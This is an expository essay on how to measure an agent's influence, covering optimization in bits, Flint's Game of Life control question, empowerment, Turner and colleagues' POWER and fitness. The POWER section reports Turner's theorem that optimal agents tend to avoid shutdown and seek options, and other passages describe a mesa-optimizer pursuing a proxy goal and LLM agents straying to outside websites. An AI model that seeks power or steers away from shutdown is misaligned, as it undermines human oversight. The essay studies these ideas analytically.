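A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that a ranking alone often can't be used to compare agents whose results depend on chance. A ranking also doesn't specify when to measure outcomes. An agent that makes things worse for a year and much better afterwards looks bad or good depending on when the outcome is measured.

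The obvious remedy is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that one can compare gambles by their average utility. In 2023 researchers looked for a satisfactory measure of optimization based on utilities but did not find one.

Scoring outcomes in bits can favor an action with lower average utility, which is why the measure had to change. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The safe action has the higher average utility, 3 against 2. But the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, the middle 0.58 and the worst 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits and scores higher than the safe action.

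Utilities bring a difficulty of their own, because their zero and their unit are arbitrary, like those of temperature scales. Adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, describes the same preferences, so neither change should affect the score. One version the researchers tried measures each utility from the worst outcome, u_min, and asks what share of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

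−log₂ [ Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_min), over x′ at least as good as x, ÷ Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_min), over all x′ ]

In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits, while the middle one scores 0. The weakness is that an impossible outcome can change these figures. Adding one with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits and the middle one's to 0.58. The researchers claimed that such an addition could push the score as low as one liked, but it actually moves the scores back toward those of the original measure. When every real outcome lies about 1,000 units above the minimum, the differences between them hardly matter. This is still a serious defect because it removes the information that the utilities were supposed to add.

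A second version converts the utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. It then scores an action by how well this distribution predicts the action's results. The researchers showed that this score equals the action's average utility plus a constant. The score's "bits" are therefore units of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the differences between actions' scores.

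They then listed six conditions for a good measure:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding a constant to all of them.
- An action that leaves average utility at its default level scores 0.
- An action with higher average utility always scores higher.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores.

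They proved that any measure satisfying all six conditions is the average of a utility function with the same preferences, shifted so that the default scores 0. One simple example is the gain in average utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, which adds little to the utility function itself. The proof still leaves room for an interesting measure, since the choice of unit could depend on the default distribution in some subtle way.

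One reader objected to the fifth condition by imagining a person who wants only income and could either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. The condition requires the job to count as more optimization, although the robbery is harder to pull off. The researchers replied that one might want to credit only useful optimization.

They also considered dropping the sixth condition. Optimization would then be the smallest disturbance to the default distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that gives an average utility at least as high as the action's. An action that lowers average utility would get a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would bring its results back up to the default average. The researchers report that this combined measure satisfies the other five conditions, but it behaves strangely near certainty. If the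 best outcome has a 99% chance by default and an action makes it certain, the divergence in their formula is infinite, even though the chance rose by only one percentage point.

### The control question

Flint approaches steering differently, through a thought experiment in the Game of Life. Each cell on the grid is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbors are on. These rules are enough for people to build working computers out of cells.

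Flint's control question concerns a board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You can set the top-left corner, a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, however you like. This corner is only one part in 10²⁰ of the board's area. The rest starts at random, and you can't see it when you choose. The question is whether you can set the corner so that, after 10⁶⁰ steps, the whole board resembles a smiley face.

Without some refinements, the answer would be no for trivial reasons. The corner has only 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ possible settings, while the board has 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ possible states, so for any given surroundings nearly all final states are out of reach. Some states can't follow from any earlier state. Flint therefore requires only that the final state closely resemble a simple target. The random region might also contain a rival pattern that steers the board toward a frown, so he asks for success in most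 surroundings, or at least in some fixed share of them. Rivals should be rare, because a particular pattern is likely to turn up somewhere on a random board of 10⁶⁰ cells only if it has fewer than about 200 cells, or 14 by 14, which is far too small for a computer.

One way to succeed might be to build an AI in the corner. It would sense its surroundings, plan, repair damage from stray gliders and spread across the board. This led Flint to his "AI hypothesis", which is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that are recognizably like an AI's. He counts something as control only if the pattern could arrange the region into any simple shape, which excludes explosions such as supernovae. If the hypothesis is true, one could define AI by this kind of influence instead of by intelligence. Definitions of intelligence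 usually assume that a system has separate inputs and outputs. A pattern in Life has no obvious boundary between the two, but one can still examine its effect on the board.

Flint illustrates the same idea with physical objects. Moving a small rock on a table has consequences forever, but nobody can use it to produce a chosen large effect decades later, because the consequences soon become unpredictable. If scientists instead sent a specimen of mold the size of that rock to Mars, with some food, and it could live there, it might cover the planet within decades. By altering its genes, the scientists could make it spread only in the northern hemisphere, or only at low altitudes. The mold's steerable consequences expand with time, whereas the rock's shrink. In 2021, Flint argued that no machine yet had expanding, steerable consequences without continuing help from people. The Mars rovers have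 had large effects on Earth, but only through the people who received their data.

The steering in these examples comes from outside. The mold has no preference for the northern hemisphere, and the scientists choose the result by choosing the specimen. Flint extends the idea to the first organism on Earth, whose descendants transformed the planet. One reader asked how that case was steerable. We can predict that life would spread, but it is much less clear that a small change to the first organism would predictably have produced a different kind of biosphere.

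### Does control require intelligence?

Trees and bacteria are the most familiar counterexamples to the AI hypothesis. They started small and reshaped the Earth without anything most people would call cognition. Flint agreed. He sees no fundamental difference in this respect between trees, bacteria, humans and future AI systems, and contrasts them all with rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens and the self-driving cars of the time. He had almost named his idea the "life hypothesis". When the critic objected that this was a very unusual definition of AI, Flint answered that any robotics conference would accept a robot as AI if it gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium.

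The reply weakens the hypothesis. If "AI-like" covers bacteria, the hypothesis is close to saying that things spread and take control because they are the sort of things that spread and take control. Flint worried that a version of it about life might be circular. Bacteria also don't meet his standard, unless someone could engineer them to produce any simple shape on demand.

Other readers argued that even a smiley face might need no intelligence inside the pattern. The designer knows the rules of Life and the statistics of the random region in advance. If some device can clear that region, the same device should work everywhere. Simple machines could then copy themselves across the board, keep count of their positions and switch on or off to draw the face. The designer would supply all the ingenuity, as with Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. One reader suggested a stricter test, in which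 the pattern must discover the rules or the regularities of its surroundings.

Flint answered that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our own universe, but rearranging that universe from a small beginning would seem to require something like an AI. If an unintelligent machine could do it, he would rather study that machine, because intelligence interests him for its capacity to direct the future. This is a reasonable defense of using the control question to study influence, but not of using it to detect search inside a pattern.

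Life is also an odd model of physics because its rules are not reversible, so information disappears, and nothing in it corresponds to the conservation of energy. In a reversible world, a machine can't just erase a random region. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that may be in either position. To force it into the desired one, a machine must move one bit of disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. In such a world, a machine that drew a face over 10⁶⁰ random cells would have to move nearly 10⁶⁰ bits of disorder into details that the picture leaves free. Because Life loses information, control could be easier there than in our universe. Flint accepted the point and asked for reversible alternatives.

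### Attempts to clear the debris

A random board in Life soon settles into what enthusiasts call ash, a scattering of small shapes that stay still or repeat. A machine in the corner would have to clear this ash before it could build anything, and a single collision can set off an explosion that leaves more ash.

In *Life inside the game of life*, an online discussion among enthusiasts, one contributor fired streams of gliders into ash. With one glider every 200 steps, a stream needed roughly 20 gliders to extend a narrow path by one cell along the diagonal, and some experiments cleared 10,000 cells. Streams with a glider every 100 or 30 steps did not seem to work, and neither did attempts at a slightly wider path. He first thought that alternating between two neighboring lanes worked, but withdrew the claim in 2015 after more trials. The results varied widely, and he ran no statistical tests.

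The recurring obstacles in these experiments are "eaters", stable shapes that absorb gliders and can block a path, and "crystals", which grow back along the glider stream toward its source. Another contributor thought that no cleaner could be completely reliable, but that a self-copying machine would need to fail less than half the time for its numbers to grow. That figure makes sense if a failed attempt destroys the machine and a successful one leaves two.

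When the control question revived interest in the problem, an enthusiast tried firing gliders along twenty adjacent lanes. The collisions made more ash than they removed, and a column of it grew back toward the guns. By October 2021, an experienced Life builder reported that a workable cleaning mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. The builder predicted that a very slow machine might draw the face with a success rate above 99%, though the mechanism was not fully proven. A more skeptical enthusiast argued that a machine can't find out what the ash contains without disturbing it and making it grow.

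Later results concern construction more than cleaning. *Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022) describes a method for building any pattern that gliders can build, using only 15 suitably placed gliders. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that colliding gliders can make almost anything one could draw by hand. But this method works in empty space, and one reader noted that a single error in the gliders' path would ruin it. The enormous distances between the gliders also encode the building instructions, so the starting pattern covers a vast area despite having few cells. The method therefore does not show that a small region can control a larger one, even on an empty board.

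Working backward from the target does not easily avoid the problem. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä proved in August 2023 that one can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem as the task of finding a board that leads to a given pattern in one step. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, so no fast general method is known for reversing even one step of Life. A designer could still choose a target that is easy to work backward from.

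### Reading a goal from attractors

Both optimization power and the control question start with a target that somebody supplies. Arbital's *Teleological Measure and agency*, a draft on a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, tries to find the target by watching where the world tends to go. It treats the universe as a deterministic program f that turns each state into the next. The procedure has four steps:

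1. Give every possible universe a starting weight, with more weight for simpler ones.
2. Keep only the universes that contain the process of interest, and rescale their weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Run them all forward, and at each time add up the weight that arrives in each state.
4. Add these totals over all times, counting later times less.

If Π is the rescaled weight and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the score of a state S is

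U(S) = Σₜ γᵗ × (total Π of the starting states that reach S after t steps)

States with high scores are attractors, and the draft interprets them as what the process prefers. A flat U means the process has little influence, because it doesn't draw the world toward any particular state.

For example, suppose a universe has four states, f sends every state to state 1, and γ is 1/2. Each state starts with weight 1/4, and from the first step on, state 1 has all the weight. State 1 scores 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.25, and each of the others scores 0.25. If f instead moves the universe through the four states in a circle, each state always has weight 1/4, so all four score 0.5 and U is flat.

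Moving in a circle is reversible, and Arbital acknowledges that reversible physics makes the measure dull. The suggested fix is to group similar states, but someone again has to choose the groups. Step 2 is also difficult because it requires a way to separate a process from the rest of the universe, and the draft doesn't provide one.

An even more basic problem is that the world has attractors of its own. If a stone sits in a universe where everything cools to the same temperature, U will peak at cold, uniform states. By the draft's rule, the stone is then influential and prefers the cold. One could subtract the score that each state gets without the stone, but that brings back the comparison with a baseline. Even then, the method could not separate goals from side effects, such as the waste heat that human activity reliably produces and hardly anyone wants.

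*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives a similar example, in which two kinds of gas start in separate halves of a container and gradually mix. If we rank states by their entropy, a measure of disorder, the gas is an optimizer that reliably moves up the ranking, although no part of it is responsible for the improvement.

### What a ranking cannot reveal

Measuring steering therefore requires a preference ordering. We cannot infer that ordering from a single outcome, because any outcome gets the highest possible score under an ordering that ranks it first. When a mind's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer what it wants and some to infer how powerful it is, then checking whether the two together predict the rest. The improvement in prediction must outweigh the added complexity of supposing that a mind is there. This is sensible advice,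 but it relies on inference to identify the goal, and optimization power can be measured only once there is a candidate goal to test.

The maze agent described earlier learned to seek red things when its programmers wanted it to seek doors. Suppose that by default it is equally likely to finish on any of eight squares, one of which has a red door. When it reaches that square, it scores 3 bits both under an ordering that puts doors first and under one that puts red things first. In a new maze, where the door is blue and a red object lies on another square, the agent goes to the red object. It still scores 3 bits for seeking red things, but 0 for seeking doors. An observer who considered only the door ordering would conclude that the agent was no longer steering.

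## Influence as what an agent could bring about

To measure steering, an observer needs a candidate goal, and often there isn't one. The observer can instead consider everything an agent could bring about, whatever it wants. On this view, influence is a capacity, which an agent can have without using it. A rich person who never spends money, for example, could still buy a company or an island.

### Empowerment

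The standard measure of this capacity is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They described it as an agent's "potential to change the world", which generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. Having a hundred possible actions gives an agent no control over the world if it always perceives the same result. To have two futures to choose from, it must be able to reliably produce either of two results that it can tell apart.

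The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. It treats the agent's actions, A, as a message and the later state of its sensors, S, as the signal that arrives. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the signal reveals, on average, about the message. This depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the definition uses whichever frequencies give the highest figure:

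Empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this maximum the channel's capacity. For n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state of the sensors just after the last action.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its own position, and at each step it can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay put. In the open, it can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only 3 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In five steps, it can reach 61 cells (5.93 bits) if it starts in the open and 21 cells (4.39 bits) if it starts in a corner.

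Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If a switch turns a light on or off as intended only 90% of the time, someone with that switch has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. The probabilities must also describe what happens when the agent intervenes, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) adopt Pearl's account of causation in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths and reduces the five-step empowerment of an agent nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can choose where the box ends up as well as where it goes itself. This increase occurs only if the agent can sense the box. Otherwise its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

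Empowerment is deliberately restricted to what the agent perceives. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, this control adds nothing to your empowerment. They say it doesn't matter how much influence an agent seems to have from a "god's eye view" of the world. The essay that proposed influence takes that outside view. One could adapt empowerment by replacing the agent's sensors with a list of large features, such as the grass cover of an island. This would measure how many large-scale outcomes the agent could choose between, but someone would again have to write the list.

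### The evolutionary motivation

Klyubin and colleagues hoped that empowerment would help explain how animals cope with a world in which a single mistake can kill them. Natural selection works through births and deaths, which seem to provide too little feedback to prepare a species for every situation. The researchers therefore proposed that organisms might benefit from a general measure of how good their situation is that they could evaluate during their lives. More sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and reach more places, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. All three increase the number of things the organism could do.

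Salge and colleagues illustrate the same point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they don't work out how it would affect their survival or number of descendants. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and preparedness as a stand-in for future fitness. They distinguish a behavioral hypothesis, that organisms with no specific goal act as if they were maximizing their empowerment, from an evolutionary hypothesis, that adaptation tends to increase organisms' empowerment over the generations. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) similarly suggest that empowerment could identify the direction in which evolution tends to move.

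Eyes show both the appeal of the idea and its limits. In a place with no light, eyes reveal nothing about the effects of an animal's actions, so if maintaining them uses resources, selecting for empowerment would remove them, as natural selection has done in some cave fish. But if the animal could produce a flash that it could see, selecting for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that this would happen even if the flash were useless. Natural selection would probably not preserve a useless flash that used resources. Salge and colleagues say that research on empowerment has not yet settled either hypothesis.

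### Estimates for language-model agents

Counting reachable states is easy on a grid but impractical for an AI agent that browses the web, where the same situation can be worded in countless ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for such agents. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, then trains a network to distinguish the observation that actually came later from random alternatives. The network does this once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. The more the action helps, the higher the estimated empowerment.

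Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment, which differs slightly from the capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined. It uses the actions the agent tends to take, instead of the action frequencies that would give the highest score, so it lies between actual and possible influence. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0, however much it changes the world, because that action carries no information. The agents in the experiments had many different goals, which made their actions vary.

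Song and colleagues first tested the method on a grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between rods, because they could calculate the correct values for both. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with these values. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Across such variations, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward.

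They then ran four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four domains, empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship in the fourth, online shopping, where agents also had to reason about prices. With all domains pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for measures of how varied an agent's behavior is. This is modest evidence that empowerment tracks general ability, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

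In one failure, 40% of the model Qwen2.5's attempts at the Reddit tasks strayed to outside websites, such as the real Reddit, so it did badly at the tasks but had high empowerment. This is a fault in a measure of task performance, but less clearly one in a measure of influence, because the model did reach more of the world. Another failure is more clearly a fault. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than a larger one because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. A measure that counts every distinguishable outcome will count trivial ones, as with the specks of dust discussed earlier.

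Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website and gave agents tasks that required logging in. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. The method identified the step that gave the agent access to more of the site, without any prior indication that logging in was important.

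### POWER

Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead consider how well an agent could do at many different goals. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent moves between them by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, with each step's reward multiplied by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Their measure, which they write in capitals, averages over goals:

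POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. An agent with three such states to choose from has a POWER of 3/4.

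POWER can also detect options that empowerment misses. Suppose a traveler's choice of stopover fixes the destination on one ticket, while another ticket lets the traveler choose each separately. Empowerment is the same for both tickets because it depends only on which places the traveler could be in at a single time. POWER is generally higher for the flexible ticket.

Turner and colleagues used this framework to study whether agents would tend to seek power. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to permanent shutdown and the right path leads to a choice of three other permanent states. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will go right in the other 18. Their main theorem generalizes this argument. If one set of long-run outcomes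 contains a copy of another, and the sets meet certain conditions about overlap, then the larger set is optimal at least as often as the smaller one across all the ways of swapping rewards between states.

The theorem does not show that real AI systems will seek power, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to perfect optimizers that can observe the whole state of a finite world, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight, whereas programmers choose rewards for a purpose. It also describes where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. Even for a perfect optimizer, the action that leads to more POWER can be the worse choice. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to only 2/3, but the second is the better choice with probability 2/3.

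POWER also assumes that the agent would find the best plan for every goal. Some choice of ticket wins the lottery, so by this definition you have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues suggest using the best plan the agent knows instead, so that POWER depends on the agent's knowledge as well as its position. In their example, an agent can reach five states, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

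### Legg–Hutter intelligence

A well-known definition of intelligence extends this idea from many goals in one world to many worlds. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They write the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score because it could do nothing else.

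The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. The formula is also difficult to use in practice because no program can compute K in general.

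One reader thought this definition made influence unnecessary. The reader argued that training would not produce mesa-optimizers unless they had some advantage, and that this advantage is intelligence and grows as their tasks become more complicated. The essay's author objected that the definition is counterfactual, since it depends on hypothetical goals, and doubted that its weighting over environments matches what people care about. But the author conceded that something like it could help show that success in training correlates with influence.

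The objection to the weighting is strong. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe our surroundings, which seems a low estimate, nothing an agent achieves in them can add more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to its score. An agent that transformed the Earth would score well only if the same abilities also earned rewards in much simpler environments.

The objection about counterfactuals is weaker, because influence is counterfactual too. But influence requires one hypothetical change to our world, while Legg and Hutter's score requires infinitely many hypothetical worlds.

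Their definition also has a drawback for studying mesa-optimizers, because it assumes that the agent's goal is to maximize its reward. A system that skillfully pursued its own objective could therefore look unintelligent. The maze agent that seeks red things, for example, would lose points wherever the reward was somewhere else, even if it was very good at finding them.

### An idle agent and a virus

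An AI system that could design a vaccine or shut down a power grid but never produces any output has high empowerment and POWER, because both measures depend on the best use it could make of its actions. Its effective empowerment is 0, because its behavior never varies. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure would be low, because it earns rewards only in environments that reward doing nothing. Legg and Hutter consider a similar case, an agent with no desire to affect its environment, and conclude that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

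That conclusion is premature, because other people may respond to what an agent could do. A guard dog that never bites can still keep burglars away. Removing the dog would make a burglary more likely, so the dog has influence in the sense of making a difference. Song and colleagues concede that empowerment does not capture such indirect effects on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

An idle system might also start to act. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it acts this year, and that acting would raise the probability of a national blackout from 0 to 0.5. Its influence on whether a blackout happens is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Influence therefore already includes unused capacity, in proportion to how likely the system is to use it. A measure of capacity can help to estimate how much damage the system could do, but not how likely it is to act.

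The problem is reversed for a virus. A virus particle drifts until it meets a suitable cell. It has no sensors in the ordinary sense, and even if we credit it with a choice between infecting the cell and leaving it alone, that choice gives it at most 1 bit, less than the grid agent has in its corner. Yet a virus that starts a pandemic can kill millions of people and close schools across the world.

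A natural pandemic happens without anyone choosing it, so its effects cannot be credited to people's capacity to choose which virus to release, in the way that Flint's scientists choose which mold to send to Mars. Reserving the word "influence" for agents would exclude what the essay was meant to measure, which is how something small can transform its surroundings. A capacity to choose between outcomes is therefore neither necessary for large effects nor enough to produce them. The virus changes the world by making copies of itself, and biologists call success at making copies fitness.

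## The case that influence reduces to fitness

Most of what a virus does to the world depends on how many copies of it exist, so the number of copies is a natural feature to start with. Under a few assumptions, if this is the only feature that counts, influence and fitness are the same quantity.

### From one extra copy to absolute fitness

Suppose a pattern, such as a bacterium, copies itself. Each copy lives for one generation and leaves m copies on average, independently of the others. Biologists would call m the absolute fitness of this type. If there are n copies at first, the expected number is nm after one generation and nmᵏ after k generations.

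Now let the feature be the number of descendants alive after k generations, and let the baseline be the same world with one copy fewer. The influence of one copy is

nmᵏ − (n − 1)mᵏ = mᵏ

Because n drops out, one copy has the same influence in a large population as in a small one. For any given number of generations, a higher m means a higher mᵏ, so ranking types by influence gives the same order as ranking them by absolute fitness, though the gaps are much wider. Over 50 generations, one copy has an influence of about 0.005 if m is 0.9, about 117 if m is 1.1, and about 9,100 if m is 1.2.

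Some biologists already measure fitness by a comparison of this kind. Coulson, Benton and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating individual contributions to population growth*, introduced a method they call "de-lifing" and applied it to Soay sheep. They delete one animal from the records, along with any young it produced that year that are still alive at the end of it, and recalculate how fast the population grew. If the population went from N to N′, and the animal accounts for x of the N′ (its surviving young, plus one if it survived itself), its contribution to growth is

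N′/N − (N′ − x)/(N − 1)

In their worked example, nine females become 16 in a year, a growth factor of 1.78. One female survives and has two surviving young. Without those three, eight females would have become 13, a factor of 1.63, so her contribution is +0.15. Another female dies and leaves no young. Without her, eight females would have become 16, a factor of 2, so her contribution is −0.22. Contributions are relative, so an animal that does worse than average gets a negative one.

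De-lifing removes an animal only from the records. Coulson and colleagues open with a line from *It's a Wonderful Life*, a film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him, but they warn readers not to take it too literally. If someone removed a dominant animal from the field, others might take its territory and do better. The method does not estimate such effects. Its result equals an animal's influence on the population's growth only if no animal affects another, and the method can't test whether that is true.

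### Expected numbers and the chance of survival

The choice of feature matters even in this simple setting. Suppose the question is whether the lineage survives at all. Without its founder, the lineage can't exist, so the founder's influence is the probability S that the lineage never dies out. It dies out only if the lines of all the founder's offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, this means that

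1 − S = e^(−mS)

The solution is about 0.18 for m = 1.1 and 0.31 for m = 1.2. The fitter type has 78 times as much influence on the expected number of descendants but less than twice as much on survival. The descendants are also unevenly distributed among lineages. With m = 1.1, the average is 117 after 50 generations, but more than four in five lineages have died out by then, and the others average roughly 660 members.

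In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found that if m = 1 + a, and the advantage a is small, a new lineage survives with a probability of about 2a. For m = 1.1, this gives 0.2. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives a more general version, 2a/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. Types with the same average number of offspring can therefore have very different chances of survival.

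Variance can even reverse the ranking. Suppose one type leaves 12 offspring with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so its m is 1.2. A second type has m = 1.1 and Poisson offspring, so its number of offspring varies less. The first type has more influence on the expected number of descendants after 50 generations, about 9,100 compared with 117. But its lineage survives with probability 0.034, compared with 0.18 for the second. Neither feature is the correct one. If fitness means m, influence on the expected number of descendants reduces to fitness, but influence on survival does not.

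Influence on survival also depends on how many copies already exist. If there are ten other copies with m = 1.1, the probability that at least one of their lines survives is 0.86. An eleventh copy raises this to 0.88, so its influence on the type's survival is only about 0.025, although its influence on the expected number is still 117.

### Reproductive value

The derivation treats all copies as equal, but a newborn rabbit is less likely to leave descendants than an adult in its prime. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher introduced reproductive value to account for such differences. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* (Borger, Komdeur and colleagues, 2023) defines the reproductive value of a category of individuals as the amount each member is expected to contribute to the gene pool of future generations.

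Suppose that each adult rabbit has two young a year and survives to the next year with probability 0.5, and that each juvenile survives to become an adult the next year with probability 0.5. For simplicity, each rabbit has only one parent. Following one adult and one juvenile forward gives these expected numbers of rabbits, counting the original animal if it is still alive:

| Years later | From one adult | From one juvenile | Ratio |
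|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 1.13 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 2.03 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 7.4 | 2.5 |

The ratio swings back and forth at first and then settles. To find where it settles, let λ be the factor by which the population eventually grows each year, and let A and J be the reproductive values of an adult and a juvenile. An individual's value, multiplied by a year's growth, must equal the total value of what it can expect to leave a year later:

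λA = 2J + 0.5A

λJ = 0.5A

The lower equation gives A = 2λJ. Substituting this into the upper one gives λ² = 1 + 0.5λ, so λ is about 1.28 and A is about 2.56J. In the long run, adding one adult has about the same influence on population size as adding 2.56 juveniles. An individual's influence after k years is roughly proportional to its reproductive value times λᵏ.

Sexual reproduction complicates this because each parent passes on only half of its genes to each of its young, so a rabbit may have thousands of descendants that carry very little of its genome. Barton and Etheridge (2011), in *The relation between reproductive value and genetic contribution*, define an individual's reproductive value as the number of copies of each of its genes that should reach distant generations, given its full pedigree of descendants. In the simplest model with two parents, this value hardly changes after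 about ten generations, however large the population is.

Barton and Etheridge's main result is that a gene's chance of surviving is proportional to the reproductive value of the individual carrying it. Among genes that do survive, the number of copies after a few tens of generations follows the same distribution regardless of who carried them. Doubling an individual's reproductive value therefore doubles each of its genes' chance of surviving, but doesn't make the surviving genes more common. In this model, ranking individuals by the expected number of copies of their genes gives the same order as ranking them by those genes' chance of survival. The two rankings can differ for the gambler because it is a type whose descendants all inherit its unusual variance, whereas the individuals in the model have different pedigrees but pass on genes under the same rules. The proportionality also holds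 approximately for genes that selection weakly favors.

Data from song sparrows on the island of Mandarte fit the theoretical prediction that expected genetic contributions settle after about 15 years. *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations* (2019) follows birds that hatched between 1992 and 1994 and survived to adulthood. By 12 to 13 years after hatching, their expected contributions correlated at above 0.95 with those after 20 years. These expectations are calculated from pedigrees, so they show how soon reproductive value becomes clear but not which genes survived.

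### The assumptions behind the reduction

Four assumptions lie behind the result that influence equals mᵏ:

- The feature is the abundance of the pattern's own lineage.
- Copies do not affect one another.
- Inheritance is faithful.
- The horizon spans several generations.

The case that influence reduces to fitness depends mostly on restricting the feature to the lineage's abundance, which leaves out everything else rabbits do, such as eating the grass.

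Relatives often do affect one another. According to *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018), a sterile worker in an insect colony has a reproductive value of zero because she can't pass on her genes. But if she feeds the queen's young, removing her could leave the colony with fewer members, in which case her influence on the number of her relatives is positive.

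Biologists can fix this by counting the help an individual gives. *The importance of elders* (2022) counts the food that people produce and pass on to others. It multiplies the amount that people of a given age produce by the effect of each extra unit on population growth. It then converts the result into the number of children a mother of that age would need to have to make the same contribution. This puts elders who have stopped having children on the same scale as young parents. Influence still reduces to fitness, but only because the definition of fitness now includes effects on other members of the lineage.

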